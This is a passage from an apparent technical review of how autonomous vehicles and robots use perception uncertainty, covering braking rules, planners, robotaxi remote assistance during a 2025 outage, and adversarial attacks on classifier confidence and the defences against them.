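| LAV, threshold 0.3 | 77.1 ± 5 | 98.7% | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Longest6, no rule | 62.6 ± 6 | 91.8% | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Longest6, threshold 0.4 | 61.9 ± 6 | 90.1% | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| Longest6, threshold 0.3 | 61.6 ± 6 | 91.6% | 1.11 | 0.17 |

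A threshold of 0.4 reduced vehicle collisions by 14 percent on the LAV routes and 7 percent on the Longest6 routes. However, the driving score on Longest6 fell because the car ran out of time more often. A stricter threshold of 0.3 made the car brake more but did not reduce collisions further.

These differences are small compared with the noise. The gain of 1.7 points on LAV would be only about 1.4 standard errors even if all 27 evaluations were independent, and chance could easily produce a gain of that size. The evaluations are not independent, because they come from just three networks. Wintel and colleagues also report the thresholds that scored best on these same routes, which favours the rule.

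Wintel and colleagues did compare the braking rule with a uniformly slower car. On LAV, the average speed was 8.2 km/h, and they lowered it by 0.5 and 1.0 km/h without using the variance. The larger reduction raised the driving score about as much as the braking rule did, but with more timeouts. Most of the signal's apparent benefit could therefore come from driving about 12 percent slower, although the car lost less time under the braking rule for a similar score. They conclude that the rule is more likely to brake in dangerous situations, which fits the timeouts but rests on a score difference that may be noise.

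One of their figures fits badly with the rest. They write that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001 percent of the roughly 700,000 frames in a full Longest6 run, which is fewer than seven frames. The route lengths and average speed imply about 20 frames a second, so the rule would have braked for at most about a third of a second in more than nine hours. Vehicle collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, or about four fewer over some 50 kilometres, and it is hard to see how so little braking could have prevented them. If the figure is a fraction mislabelled as a percentage, the limit would be 700 frames, or 35 seconds, which is easier to believe.

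Wintel and colleagues also looked at the 100 moments with the highest variance in a Longest6 run. In 83, the car was interacting with other road users, often while changing lanes or crossing a junction. A collision occurred in 7 of the 100 moments, and the car did something else unsafe in 9 more. They could find no reason for the high variance in 17. Sometimes the variance rose while the car was standing still, just before it set off. A rule that stops the car when variance is high would have kept it there, which may explain some of the timeouts.

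The rule may also compensate for a weakness in this particular planner. In the collision that Wintel and colleagues illustrate, the car had followed a randomly selected plan with a poor speed. A controller that used the median speed of the 128 plans might avoid such outliers without braking when the plans disagreed, but the researchers did not test one.

### What recorded drives leave out

The comparison with a slower car requires a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what happens next. Many planning studies use recorded drives instead, as in SafePath's main test. *UncAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses uncertainty in the map a car builds from its cameras. Its network predicts a position for each point on a lane boundary and a spread around that position. The planner then rejects candidate paths that cross areas where a boundary may lie or that come too close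 to predicted traffic.

They added this to VAD, an existing planning network, and checked the planned paths against the nuScenes recordings. The average collision rate fell from 0.23 to 0.17 percent, and the rate of leaving the drivable area fell from 1.39 to 0.80 percent. A second planner improved from 0.10 to 0.07 percent. The gain for VAD depends on how far ahead one looks:

| Time ahead | Collision rate, VAD | Collision rate with map uncertainty |
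|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| 2 seconds | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| 3 seconds | 0.43% | 0.28% |

A car that replans several times a second drives only the first part of each planned path. Over the first second, the collision rate was slightly higher with map uncertainty than without it. Differences this small may be noise, but the improvement came entirely after the first second, in a part of the path that the car would usually replan before reaching.

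A recording also does not show the effects of slowing down, such as a following driver's reaction to sudden braking. The next camera image comes from where the human driver went, so slowing down never gives the network more images of an unclear object. Another standard measure, displacement error, is the distance between the planned path and the one the human took. A planner that slows down where the human did not scores worse on it, even if slowing down was sensible.

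### Uncertainty as an input to the driving policy

Researchers can give the uncertainty to the driving network and let it learn how to respond, instead of writing a rule for when to slow down. *Driving Through Ghosts* (Bühler, Gaidon and colleagues, 2020) used this approach against false alarms. The network receives a top-down grid of the street in which each detected object appears with a strength equal to its confidence, and it learns to imitate an expert who knows which objects are real. If low-confidence objects usually turn out to be false, the network can learn to keep driving when one appears.

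In CARLA, they added false objects near the car and drew their confidence from a range that was mostly lower than that of real objects. They compared an agent trained on clean data with one trained on noisy data and confidence:

| Agent | False objects in test | Use of confidence | Average speed (m/s) | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | No | None | 4.2 | 0% |
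| Trained on clean data | Yes | None | 3.2 | 0% |
| Trained on clean data | Yes | Drops objects with low scores | 4.0 | 5% |
| Trained on noisy data | Yes | Receives it as an input | 4.2 | 5% |

The agent that treated every false object as real drove about a quarter slower and had no collisions, while the agent that received classifier confidence returned to full speed and collided in 5 percent of runs. Bühler and colleagues warn that the collision figures have low statistical significance. Their success rates differ in steps of 2.5 percentage points, which suggests 40 runs per setting, so 5 percent would be two collisions. If two equally safe agents had two collisions between them, the same agent would have both about half the time.

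The experiment shows that confidence can reduce needless braking, which was its purpose. It is weaker evidence that the network needed the confidence values, because the two agents also had different training data. An agent trained on false objects without their confidence might also have learned to ignore some of them. With a simulated 32-beam laser scanner and a real detection network, the agent that received confidence collided in 5 percent of runs, compared with 10 percent for one that dropped every object with confidence below 0.5. With 64 beams, both agents collided in 5 percent of runs.

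Missed objects are harder to handle, since there is nothing to draw faintly on the grid. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) studied them in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* Their agent had to drive 150 metres along a straight road in the CARLA simulator behind two vehicles that kept braking. It could only accelerate or brake, and it learned by trial and error, with rewards for speed and a penalty for failure. The researchers sometimes removed vehicles from its view. They also told one version of the agent exactly which vehicles were missing, which is more information than any classifier could provide.

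They tested each agent in 60 trials with a complete view and in 60 trials in which the view kept changing:

| Agent | Finished, complete view | Finished, changing view | Average gap to vehicle in front, changing view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw vehicles vanish in training | 85% | 0% | 23 m |
| Vehicles vanished in training, no warning | 70% | 58% | 38 m |
| Vehicles vanished in training, exact warning | 60% | 33% | 29 m |

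In tests by Grabowsky and colleagues, training with missing vehicles made the agent drive defensively, and that alone raised its success rate with a changing view from 0 to 58 percent. Adding the warning lowered the rate to 33 percent. The agent with the warning also finished less often than the one without it in every other condition they tested.

The paper emphasizes that the informed agent adapted better and drove faster. The agent covered about a third more ground per time step, and in one sample drive it closed the gap when its view was complete and widened it when vehicles were missing from view. Its episodes were also shorter, but partly because a collision ends an episode early. The share of finished trials is a better measure of whether the information made driving safer, and the agent that simply stayed further back finished a larger share.

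Exact information about missing vehicles can't be harmful in itself, because an agent could learn to ignore it. The informed agent earned 16 percent less reward with a changing view, so it was also worse at the task it was trained for. Training must have ended with a poor policy, perhaps because the agent needed more than its two million training steps to learn from the larger input. Grabowsky and colleagues describe one training run per condition, and another run might reverse the order. The experiment does establish that a network may not learn to use an uncertainty signal well, even when the signal is perfect.

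### Robots that learn from collisions and failed tasks

An earlier robot study built caution into the cost of an action instead. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, wanted a small drone and a radio-controlled car to learn about obstacles by bumping into them gently. A network takes a camera image and a planned sequence of commands and predicts the probability of a collision. Several copies, trained on different samples of the data and run with dropout, give slightly different answers. The robot uses a pessimistic estimate:

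$$\tilde{P} = L(\text{mean} + \lambda \times \text{standard deviation}), \qquad L(y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-y}}$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the networks' raw outputs, before the function L turns them into probabilities. If five networks give −10, −8, −6, −4 and −2, the mean is −6, which corresponds to a collision probability of 0.0025. The standard deviation is 2.8, so with λ = 1 the pessimistic estimate is 0.04, sixteen times the probability at the mean.

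Kahn and colleagues use the raw outputs because probabilities near 0 and 1 hide disagreement. If all five outputs were 4 lower, the networks would disagree just as much, but every probability would be below 0.003, so the probabilities would barely differ. The same applies to an ensemble of road classifiers that are all above 99 percent confident.

The collision penalty is this probability multiplied by the square of the speed, as in the smooth speed rule described earlier. Under that rule, a sixteenfold rise in the collision probability lowers the best speed by about 60 percent. The robot therefore starts slowly, has its first collisions at low speed, and speeds up as the networks' predictions converge.

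Kahn and colleagues report that, in simulation and with real vehicles, their method led to substantially fewer dangerous collisions during training than methods that ignored uncertainty, and a better balance between those collisions and final performance. Any slow robot would have few dangerous collisions, because collisions are dangerous only at high speed. The stronger result is that the robot still learned its task, which a permanent speed limit might have prevented.

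More recent robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce motor commands. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe their work as the first study of calibration in such models. They found miscalibration and proposed two lightweight corrections. One averages the confidence over several wordings of the same instruction, and the other fits a separate confidence correction for each component of the movement.

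A model can be unsure which movement to make and still be likely to complete the task. If a robot can reach around a cup on either side, the model may give each side a probability of 0.5 and succeed with both. A controller that slowed down at 0.5 would lose time needlessly. *VLAConf* (2026) therefore first scores how well successful demonstrations support a situation, then uses the outcomes of attempts to turn that score into a probability of success. Its tests include real robots. *CalVLA* (2026) uses task outcomes to train the model's own action confidence, without a separate failure detector.

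Both bring the score closer to what a controller needs, but a better score does not guarantee that the robot performs better. *CalVLA* concludes that researchers must evaluate confidence and controller performance together. KnowNo's trials with a real robot arm did measure completed tasks, but the improvement came from a person's answers, not from slower movement.

### Robotaxis that stop and ask

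Asking a person for help works well when one robot asks one person, but many requests at once can cause delays. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Videos showed driverless Waymo taxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports Waymo's explanation that it designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that they occasionally ask a remote worker for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and Waymo acknowledged that slow responses contributed to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

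The company thus confirms that cars waiting for confirmation helped to block the streets, but not how much of the congestion they caused. According to text messages in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), an account of how the mayor handled the outage, he told Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of its cars was keeping a fire truck from an active fire. Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m., and at 8:24 p.m. the chief executive told the mayor that all the locations he had reported were clear.

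GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, gives larger numbers. It reports that Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times that day, that people had to move about 60 of the cars by hand, and that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. These figures are second-hand, and some of the long stops may have been ordinary traffic jams.

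Such a system can fail suddenly. If ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 20 a minute. Cars rarely wait long when 15 requests arrive each minute, but at 40 a minute the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. Stationary cars also slow the traffic around them, including any staff on their way to move them.

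The number of workers a fleet needs depends on how many cars are uncertain at the same time, and the average request rate on normal days does not measure this. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told reporters that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

The outage was a large test of the fallback action, not of softmax confidence, since it is unclear from these accounts what triggers a request. A lower speed would not have helped, because the cars that caused the trouble had already stopped. Treating an intersection as a four-way stop was already the slower, more careful option, and it seems to have worked most of the time. In its explanation, Waymo doesn't say how many mistakes the confirmation requests prevented, so nobody outside the company can weigh that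 benefit against the blocked streets.

A car can also block a street without a citywide emergency. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that a storm flooded two lanes of a San Francisco street in November 2026. A Waymo stopped in front of the water, in one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. It was reasonable not to drive into water of unknown depth, but the car stopped in a bad place. During the 2025 outage, Waymo's chief executive wrote to the mayor that in heavy congestion it may be best for the cars to pull over. To do that, a car has to begin its fallback while it still has room to reach the kerb.

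## How attacks and adversarial training change confidence

A classifier can err by accident, as in fog or on an unfamiliar object, but an attacker can also cause errors deliberately by making a small, calculated change to the image. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. If the classifier is confident in its wrong answer, a rule that slows the vehicle only at low confidence will not slow it.

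### Small changes and confident errors

Anyone can fool a classifier by swapping the whole picture, so researchers limit the size of the change. If δ is the change to the image, the attacker must satisfy

$$\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

The bars stand for a measure of size. Two common choices are the largest change to any single colour value and the straight-line length of the whole change. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) uses the first measure and lets each colour value change by at most 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, where 255 is the number of steps between darkest and brightest. Robust accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on images attacked within a stated limit.

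In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) describe a standard network that correctly labelled a photograph of a Samoyed dog with 40.1 percent confidence. After a change of at most 0.03 per colour value, or about 8 steps on a 0–255 scale, it labelled the photograph "Eskimo" with 76 percent confidence. A controller with a 70 percent confidence threshold would have rejected the correct label and accepted the wrong one.

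Such small changes can add up, as in a made-up linear classifier that separates "pedestrian" from "clear road" using the 3,072 colour values of a small image. Each value has a weight of 0.05 or −0.05. For one picture of a pedestrian, the logit for "pedestrian" is 2 higher than the logit for "clear road", which gives a confidence of 0.88. If an attacker moves every colour value by 8/255 in the direction that favours "clear road", each change shifts the gap by only 0.0016, but together they shift it by 4.8. The classifier then outputs "clear road" with a confidence of 0.94. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the gap by about 0.09. Neural networks are not linear overall, but many are close to linear over short distances.

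The image crosses a boundary between the two labels, where both classes have a probability of 0.5. An attack that stopped there would leave the confidence low, and the vehicle would slow down. But many attacks maximize the training loss, which keeps rising as the probability of the true class approaches zero, so they continue past the boundary as far as the limit allows. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) reports this pattern in detectors of AI-made images, which became overconfident about the images they misclassified under attack. Their ECE rose substantially.

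### Attacks that leave the label alone

An attacker can also change the confidence without changing the answer. When given another version of the Samoyed picture, altered within the same limit, the network still gave the right label, but its confidence fell to 2.3 percent. Lowering confidence this way could make a vehicle stop for no reason, and raising it could keep a vehicle from slowing down when the answer is doubtful. A developer who monitors only accuracy would miss both attacks, because the labels don't change.

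In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) tested such attacks on two kinds of network and three image datasets. The results below are for a convolutional network that recognises German traffic signs. The network's accuracy was 97.2 percent throughout.

| Attack | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Lowers confidence | 59.1% | 39.6% |
| Raises confidence | 99.8% | 2.9% |
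| Lowers it on right answers, raises it on wrong ones | 59.7% | 41.9% |
| Moves it to random values | 59.9% | 39.9% |

Lowering the classifier's confidence would severely disrupt a vehicle with a confidence threshold of 0.9. Because confidence averaged 59.1 percent, at least a third of the images must have scored below the threshold, even though the classifier was as accurate as before.

The attack that raises confidence is more dangerous for a controller than its comparatively small effect on the ECE, a rise of one point, suggests. If the average confidence is 99.8 percent and 2.8 percent of the answers are wrong, the wrong answers must have an average confidence of at least about 90 percent, even if they account for the whole shortfall from 100 percent. The ECE hardly changes because few answers are wrong, but the controller should have slowed the vehicle in those cases.

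The combined attack is the worst case for calibration. Take a classifier with K classes and accuracy q. If the attacker pushed every right answer down to the minimum confidence of 1/K and every wrong answer up to 1, the ECE would be

$$q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1 - q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

For the CIFAR-100 network, which was right on 88.1 percent of images, the highest expected calibration error (ECE) an attack could cause is 0.99. The attack raised the ECE from 0.05 to 0.61, and it fell short of the limit partly because Obadinma and colleagues restricted the number of attempts per image. Even below that limit, the attack tends to give wrong answers higher confidence than right ones, so a confidence threshold can select the wrong answers.

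Lowering confidence was easier than raising it. For traffic signs that started near 90 percent, an attacker who could only observe the network's outputs needed about 12 attempts on average to lower confidence by 10 points and about 99 to raise it by 10. Combining two networks helped only partly. When Obadinma and colleagues averaged a convolutional network with a Vision Transformer, attacks aimed at the transformer still cut the pair's average confidence from 92 percent to between 64 and 71 percent. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) has since adapted both kinds of attack to networks that classify the nodes of a graph, so the problem is not specific to images.

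These attacks alter the digital image. A roadside attacker without access to the camera's data would need a physical change that works at many distances, angles and light levels, which is harder. The traffic-sign results therefore show how fragile the score is, but not how often a real vehicle would be attacked successfully.

### Which defences helped

Obadinma and colleagues tested several defences against the combined attack. One was their own method, compression scaling, which moves low scores into a higher, narrower range. They also trained networks on their own calibration attacks, and tested "attack against attackers", an existing method that processes the network's output. The table shows results for the convolutional network.

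| Defence | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE under attack, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, traffic signs | ECE under attack, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 60.6% | 97.2% | 41.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 64.3% | 97.2% | 39.6% |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 50.4% | 96.8% | 32.4% |
| Standard adversarial training | 79.0% | 43.1% | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 21.8% | 97.2% | 9.7% |
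| Attack against attackers | 88.0% | 22.5% | 97.2% | 7.1% |

Temperature scaling hardly helped, as expected, because it was fitted on clean images. Compression scaling did well across the tests, but its low ECE is weak evidence of its value for control. The method raises nearly all low scores, including those on images where low confidence is warranted, and this brings confidence closer to accuracy because most of the answers are right. It also largely preserves the order of the scores, so wrong answers that scored above right ones because of the attack tend to stay above them.

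Another option is to detect the attacks, but the results are mixed. On traffic signs, one detector was right 98 percent of the time against an ordinary attack that changes the label, but only 50.5 percent of the time, about chance, against the attack that raises confidence. The same detector was almost perfect when the attacker used the network's internal gradients instead of only its outputs.

### Standard adversarial training

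Adversarial training is a common defence against attacks that change the label. It replaces each training image with the version that is hardest for the network within the limit:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta_n\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n + \delta_n),\, y_n\big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, f_θ for its output, x_n for a training image, y_n for its label and ℓ for the cross-entropy loss. The inner maximum represents the attacker choosing the change to the image, and the outer minimum represents the developer choosing the weights.

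Each training step starts with a small batch of labelled images. The program holds the weights fixed and searches for a change to each image, no larger than ε, that makes the loss as large as possible. It then holds the changes fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels. This changes the network slightly, so the program has to search again for the next batch. The search usually runs the network several times per image, which makes training much slower, and it may miss the worst change.

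The invented classifier that tells pedestrians from posts by one measurement, x, shows why this tends to lower confidence. Let its probability of "pedestrian" be 1/(1 + e^(−ax)), where training sets the slope a. Half of the pedestrians have x = 2 and half have x = 0.5, while half of the posts have x = −2 and half have x = −0.5. With ordinary training, the classifier labels every picture correctly, and training keeps increasing a because a steeper slope always reduces the loss.

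Now suppose an attacker can move x by up to 1. A pedestrian at 2 moves to 1 and stays on the right side of the boundary, so a steeper slope still helps. A pedestrian at 0.5 moves to −0.5, on the wrong side, where a steeper slope makes the classifier more confident in a wrong answer and increases the loss. The two effects balance at a slope of about 0.84, with these results:

| Pedestrian | Answer without attack | Answer under attack |
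|---|---|---|
| x = 2 | Right, confidence 0.84 | Right, confidence 0.70 |
| x = 0.5 | Right, confidence 0.60 | Wrong, confidence 0.60 |

With a slope of 10, the classifier would have made the same error under attack with a confidence of 0.993. At the gentler slope, a controller that rejects answers with confidence below 0.65 would catch the error. But the adversarially trained classifier is heavily underconfident when there is no attack. It gets every picture right with an average confidence of 0.72, and the same threshold would reject half of these right answers.

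### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks compared

In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with ordinarily trained versions of the same designs. The ordinary CIFAR networks were highly confident in both right and wrong answers, while the adversarially trained ones were generally less confident in both. Under a gradient-based attack, the ordinary networks were more confident when wrong than when right. The adversarially trained networks were still more confident when right, so their confidence could still be used to flag errors.

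This advantage did not extend to clean images, where confidence separated right from wrong answers about equally well in both groups, and the ordinary network did best on ImageNet. The two groups also did about equally well under a random-search attack, which needs no gradients. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that adversarially trained networks overfit the kind of attack used in training. In a vehicle that rarely or never faces an attack, the lower confidence of these networks would not separate right from wrong answers any better.

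Their ECE figures for CIFAR-10 suggest a large improvement in calibration:

| Networks | Clean images | Gradient-based attack | Random-search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The 0.67 for ordinary networks on clean images cannot be a normal ECE. Such networks usually classify over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so if they are also highly confident, their average gap between confidence and accuracy cannot be much more than 0.1. The paper's definition of ECE includes an adjustable exponent, and a high exponent gives more weight to the largest gaps, which might explain the figure.

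By contrast, *RobustBench* (2020), the public benchmark from which Grabinski and colleagues took their adversarially trained networks, reports an average ECE of 21 percent for robust CIFAR-10 networks and 4 percent for an ordinary one. The 21 percent is close to the 0.19 in the table, so the two sets of results differ on the ordinary networks. The best temperature for most of the robust networks was below 1, which means they were underconfident. Temperature scaling narrowed the gap in ECE between the robust networks and the ordinary one but did not close it.

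Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, found the same underconfidence by attacking the networks. On CIFAR-10, calibration error without an attack was 3.1 percent after standard training and 20.7 percent after adversarial training. An attack that raised the adversarially trained network's confidence without changing its predicted labels reduced its calibration error to 11.9 percent. On ImageNet, a similar attack reduced the error from 9.0 to 0.9 percent. The networks must have been underconfident, since raising their confidence improved calibration this much.

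Underconfidence on clean images can be useful when conditions get worse. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) measured the ECE of CIFAR-10 networks on clean images and on images with distortions such as blur:

| Training | ECE, clean images | ECE, distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.9% | 16.6% |
| Adversarial, limit per colour value | 3.9% | 10.8% |
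| Adversarial, limit on total length | 3.7% | 10.5% |

If a network is 15 points overconfident in fog, lowering its confidence by 5 points brings that confidence closer to its accuracy. The same reduction makes a well-calibrated network underconfident on a clear day. The increase on clean images was about one point, far less than in the networks that RobustBench and Emde and colleagues tested, so the amount of underconfidence depends heavily on how the developer trains the network.

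In a larger 2025 study, *Beyond Accuracy* (not the satellite study with the same short title), Robin Hesse and colleagues measured 326 ImageNet classifiers and found no reliable calibration benefit from adversarial training. They compared 11 adversarially trained models with ordinary counterparts. Adversarial training raised the share of accuracy that survived an attack from 12 to 52 percent, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 82 to 74 percent. Calibration error rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068 on a combined measure that cannot be compared with the ECE figures above. This is weak evidence of harm, because chance alone would produce an increase that large 10 to 20 percent of the time. Across all 326 models, robustness and calibration error were not significantly correlated.

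The 2022 finding therefore holds only in a narrower form. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident, and their confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones under the kind of attack used in training. Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge that these networks are not generally better calibrated on ordinary images.

Adversarial training may also make confidence harder to manipulate. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* reports that 15 CIFAR-10 and 8 ImageNet networks resisted tampering with their calibration. Emde and colleagues found less reassuring results on ImageNet, where the most damaging attack raised the calibration error of an ordinary network from 3.7 to 47.2 percent and that of an adversarially trained network from 9.0 to 13.5 percent. The adversarially trained network's error rose much less, but it was higher before the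 attack.

### Easily attacked images

Robustness and calibration are also related within a single network. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured how small a change to each test image from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet was enough to alter an ordinary network's answer. They sorted the images by the size of this change and divided them into ten equal groups.

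Accuracy and confidence were both lowest for the images that were easiest to attack. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, and the gap was generally largest for these images. For the images that were hardest to attack, the expected calibration error (ECE) was close to zero. ImageNet was a partial exception, because confidence was relatively well calibrated even for its most easily attacked images. When Qin and colleagues trained the same network several times, its probabilities also varied more between runs for easily attacked images than for others.

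One explanation is that an easily attacked image lies close to the boundary between two classes. The network should be unsure there, but ordinary training raises its confidence anyway. Hesse and colleagues compared whole networks rather than images within one network, so their result does not contradict this explanation.

Qin and colleagues used the pattern to change the training labels. Normally the correct class has a target probability of 1. Label smoothing lowers that target and divides the remainder among the classes, so the network has less reason to push its confidence towards 1. Their method sets a separate target t for each group of images, using the confidence and accuracy of the matching group in held-out data:

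$$t_{\text{new}} = t_{\text{old}} - \alpha\,(\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy})$$

Suppose the network has a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80 on the most easily attacked group. With α = 0.5, the target for that group falls from 1 to 0.95. It falls again after each pass through the training data until confidence matches accuracy. The target does not change for a group that is already calibrated.

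Qin and colleagues attack each training image once to sort the images and decide how much to soften their labels. Unlike adversarial training, their method then trains the network on the unaltered images. They report better calibration than with earlier forms of label smoothing, especially on shifted data, and a further gain when they applied the method to ensembles. The sorting adds no delay when the finished network is running.

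### A bound on the worst calibration error

Testing a network against known attacks cannot show how it would do against a better one. Emde and colleagues therefore define the certified calibration error, the largest ECE that any attacker could cause by changing every image in a test set by at most R:

$$\text{CCE}(R) = \max_{\|\delta_n\|_2 \le R \text{ for every } n} \text{ECE}$$

To estimate it, they need a classifier that guarantees, for each image, that no change within R can alter the label and that the confidence stays between known lower and upper limits. They obtain both guarantees through randomized smoothing, which combines a network's outputs on many noisy copies of an image.

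The worst Brier score for the chosen class then follows directly. The attacker lowers the confidence of each right answer to its lower limit and raises that of each wrong answer to its upper limit. The worst ECE is harder to find because it depends on the bins. Suppose 100 answers all have a confidence of 0.90, and 90 of them are right. The ECE is zero. If an attacker can move each score to anywhere between 0.80 and 0.95 and lowers every score to 0.80, the ECE is only 0.10. If the attacker instead moves the right answers to 0.80 and the wrong ones to 0.95, they fall into different bins and their gaps no longer cancel:

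$$0.9 \times 0.20 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.275$$

No score moved by more than 0.10, but a threshold of 0.90 would now accept only wrong answers.

Emde and colleagues search numerically for the worst arrangement when there are thousands of images. Their search found larger errors than two simpler methods did, but it can still miss the maximum. They call the result an approximate certificate, and a safety case could not treat it as a strict bound.

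They also trained networks against attackers who aim to worsen calibration instead of changing labels. Starting from adversarially trained networks, they continued training for ten passes through the data. One version used attacks on the Brier score and the other used attacks on the ECE. The table shows the approximate worst-case ECE on CIFAR-10:

| Limit R on total change | Standard adversarial training | Training against Brier attacks | Training against ECE attacks |
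|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 27.8% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 49.3% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 56.4% | 52.1% | 47.1% |

The new training lowered the worst-case error by up to about nine points, and the networks in each row have similar certified accuracy. The gain was largest at the wider limits and only marginal on ImageNet. The resulting scores would still be of little use to a controller. Even after the best training in the table, an attacker's change of length 0.50 to a CIFAR-10 image might cause an average gap of 41 points between confidence and accuracy. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image, moves each colour value by about 2 of its 255 steps.

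### Does lower confidence cause robustness?

Adversarial training often makes a network both more robust and less confident. The comparisons above do not show that lowering a network's confidence would by itself make it harder to fool, because adversarial training also changes what the network learns from its images and where it draws the boundaries between classes. These changes could produce the robustness, with lower confidence as a side effect. The lower confidence could also come from lower accuracy on clean images.

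Lowering a classifier's confidence does not by itself make it more robust. Temperature scaling can lower confidence, but it changes no labels, so any altered image that fooled the network before still fools it afterwards. Adversarial training also made the pedestrian-and-post classifier less confident but no more robust. It reduced the slope from 10 to 0.84 and left the boundary at x = 0, so the same attack succeeds against half of the pictures with either slope.

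Lowering confidence during training could still have a different effect from lowering it afterwards, because it can change the decision boundary as well as the scores. To test this, researchers have to vary only the confidence target during training, then measure robust accuracy with attacks suited to each network. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training lowers confidence for a different purpose. It trains a network to assign low confidence to attacked images so that the system can reject them, even when the network misclassifies them.

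## Whether training for lower confidence improves robustness

A network can withstand an attack by labelling the altered image correctly, or by giving a wrong label with confidence so low that the vehicle rejects it. Robustness tests need to measure these two outcomes separately.

### Robust error with and without rejection

Robust error is the share of test images for which an attacker can cause a wrong answer with some change δ within the limit ε. It equals 1 minus robust accuracy. For N images,

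$$\text{RErr} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_n+\delta) \neq y_n\big]$$

Here f gives the predicted class, y_n is the true class, and the bold 1 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) adapted this measure to a system that rejects every answer with confidence below a threshold τ. Robust error with rejection is A/B, where A is the number of images for which some allowed change produces a wrong answer with confidence of at least τ, and B is the number for which some allowed change, or no change, produces any answer with confidence of at least τ.

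Suppose an attacker can make a network misclassify 900 of 1,000 images but can raise the wrong answer's confidence to the threshold on only 300 of them. Suppose also that 990 images have at least one version that passes the threshold. Robust error is 90 percent without rejection and 300/990, or about 30 percent, with it. On the other 600 images, the vehicle rejects every error the attacker can cause, and robust error with rejection counts these as successes. It also excludes attacks that make the vehicle reject a correct answer.

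### Training towards uncertainty

Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) uses half of each training batch unaltered, with the usual labels. For the other half, the program does the following:

1. It searches within the limit for the change that gives any wrong class the highest confidence.
2. It measures the largest change to any colour value.
3. It replaces the label with a mix of the true label and equal probabilities for all classes.
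4. It adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to that mix.

The CCAT search differs from the one in standard adversarial training, which lowers the probability of the true class as far as possible. Given a choice between two outputs over three classes, the standard search would select 0.10 for the true class and 0.45 for each of the others. The CCAT search would select 0.25 for the true class and 0.70 and 0.05 for the others, because a controller would be more likely to accept a wrong answer at 0.70 than at 0.45.

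The mix depends on the size of the change. With K classes, the target for the true class is

$$\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

and every other class gets (1 − λ)/K. With ten classes, the target falls steeply:

| Change, as a share of the limit | λ | Target for the true class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
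| 5% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 20% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.10 |

For colour photographs, Stutz and colleagues used a limit of 0.03, about 7.7 steps on the 0–255 scale. Even a one-step change lowers the target confidence to 0.32.

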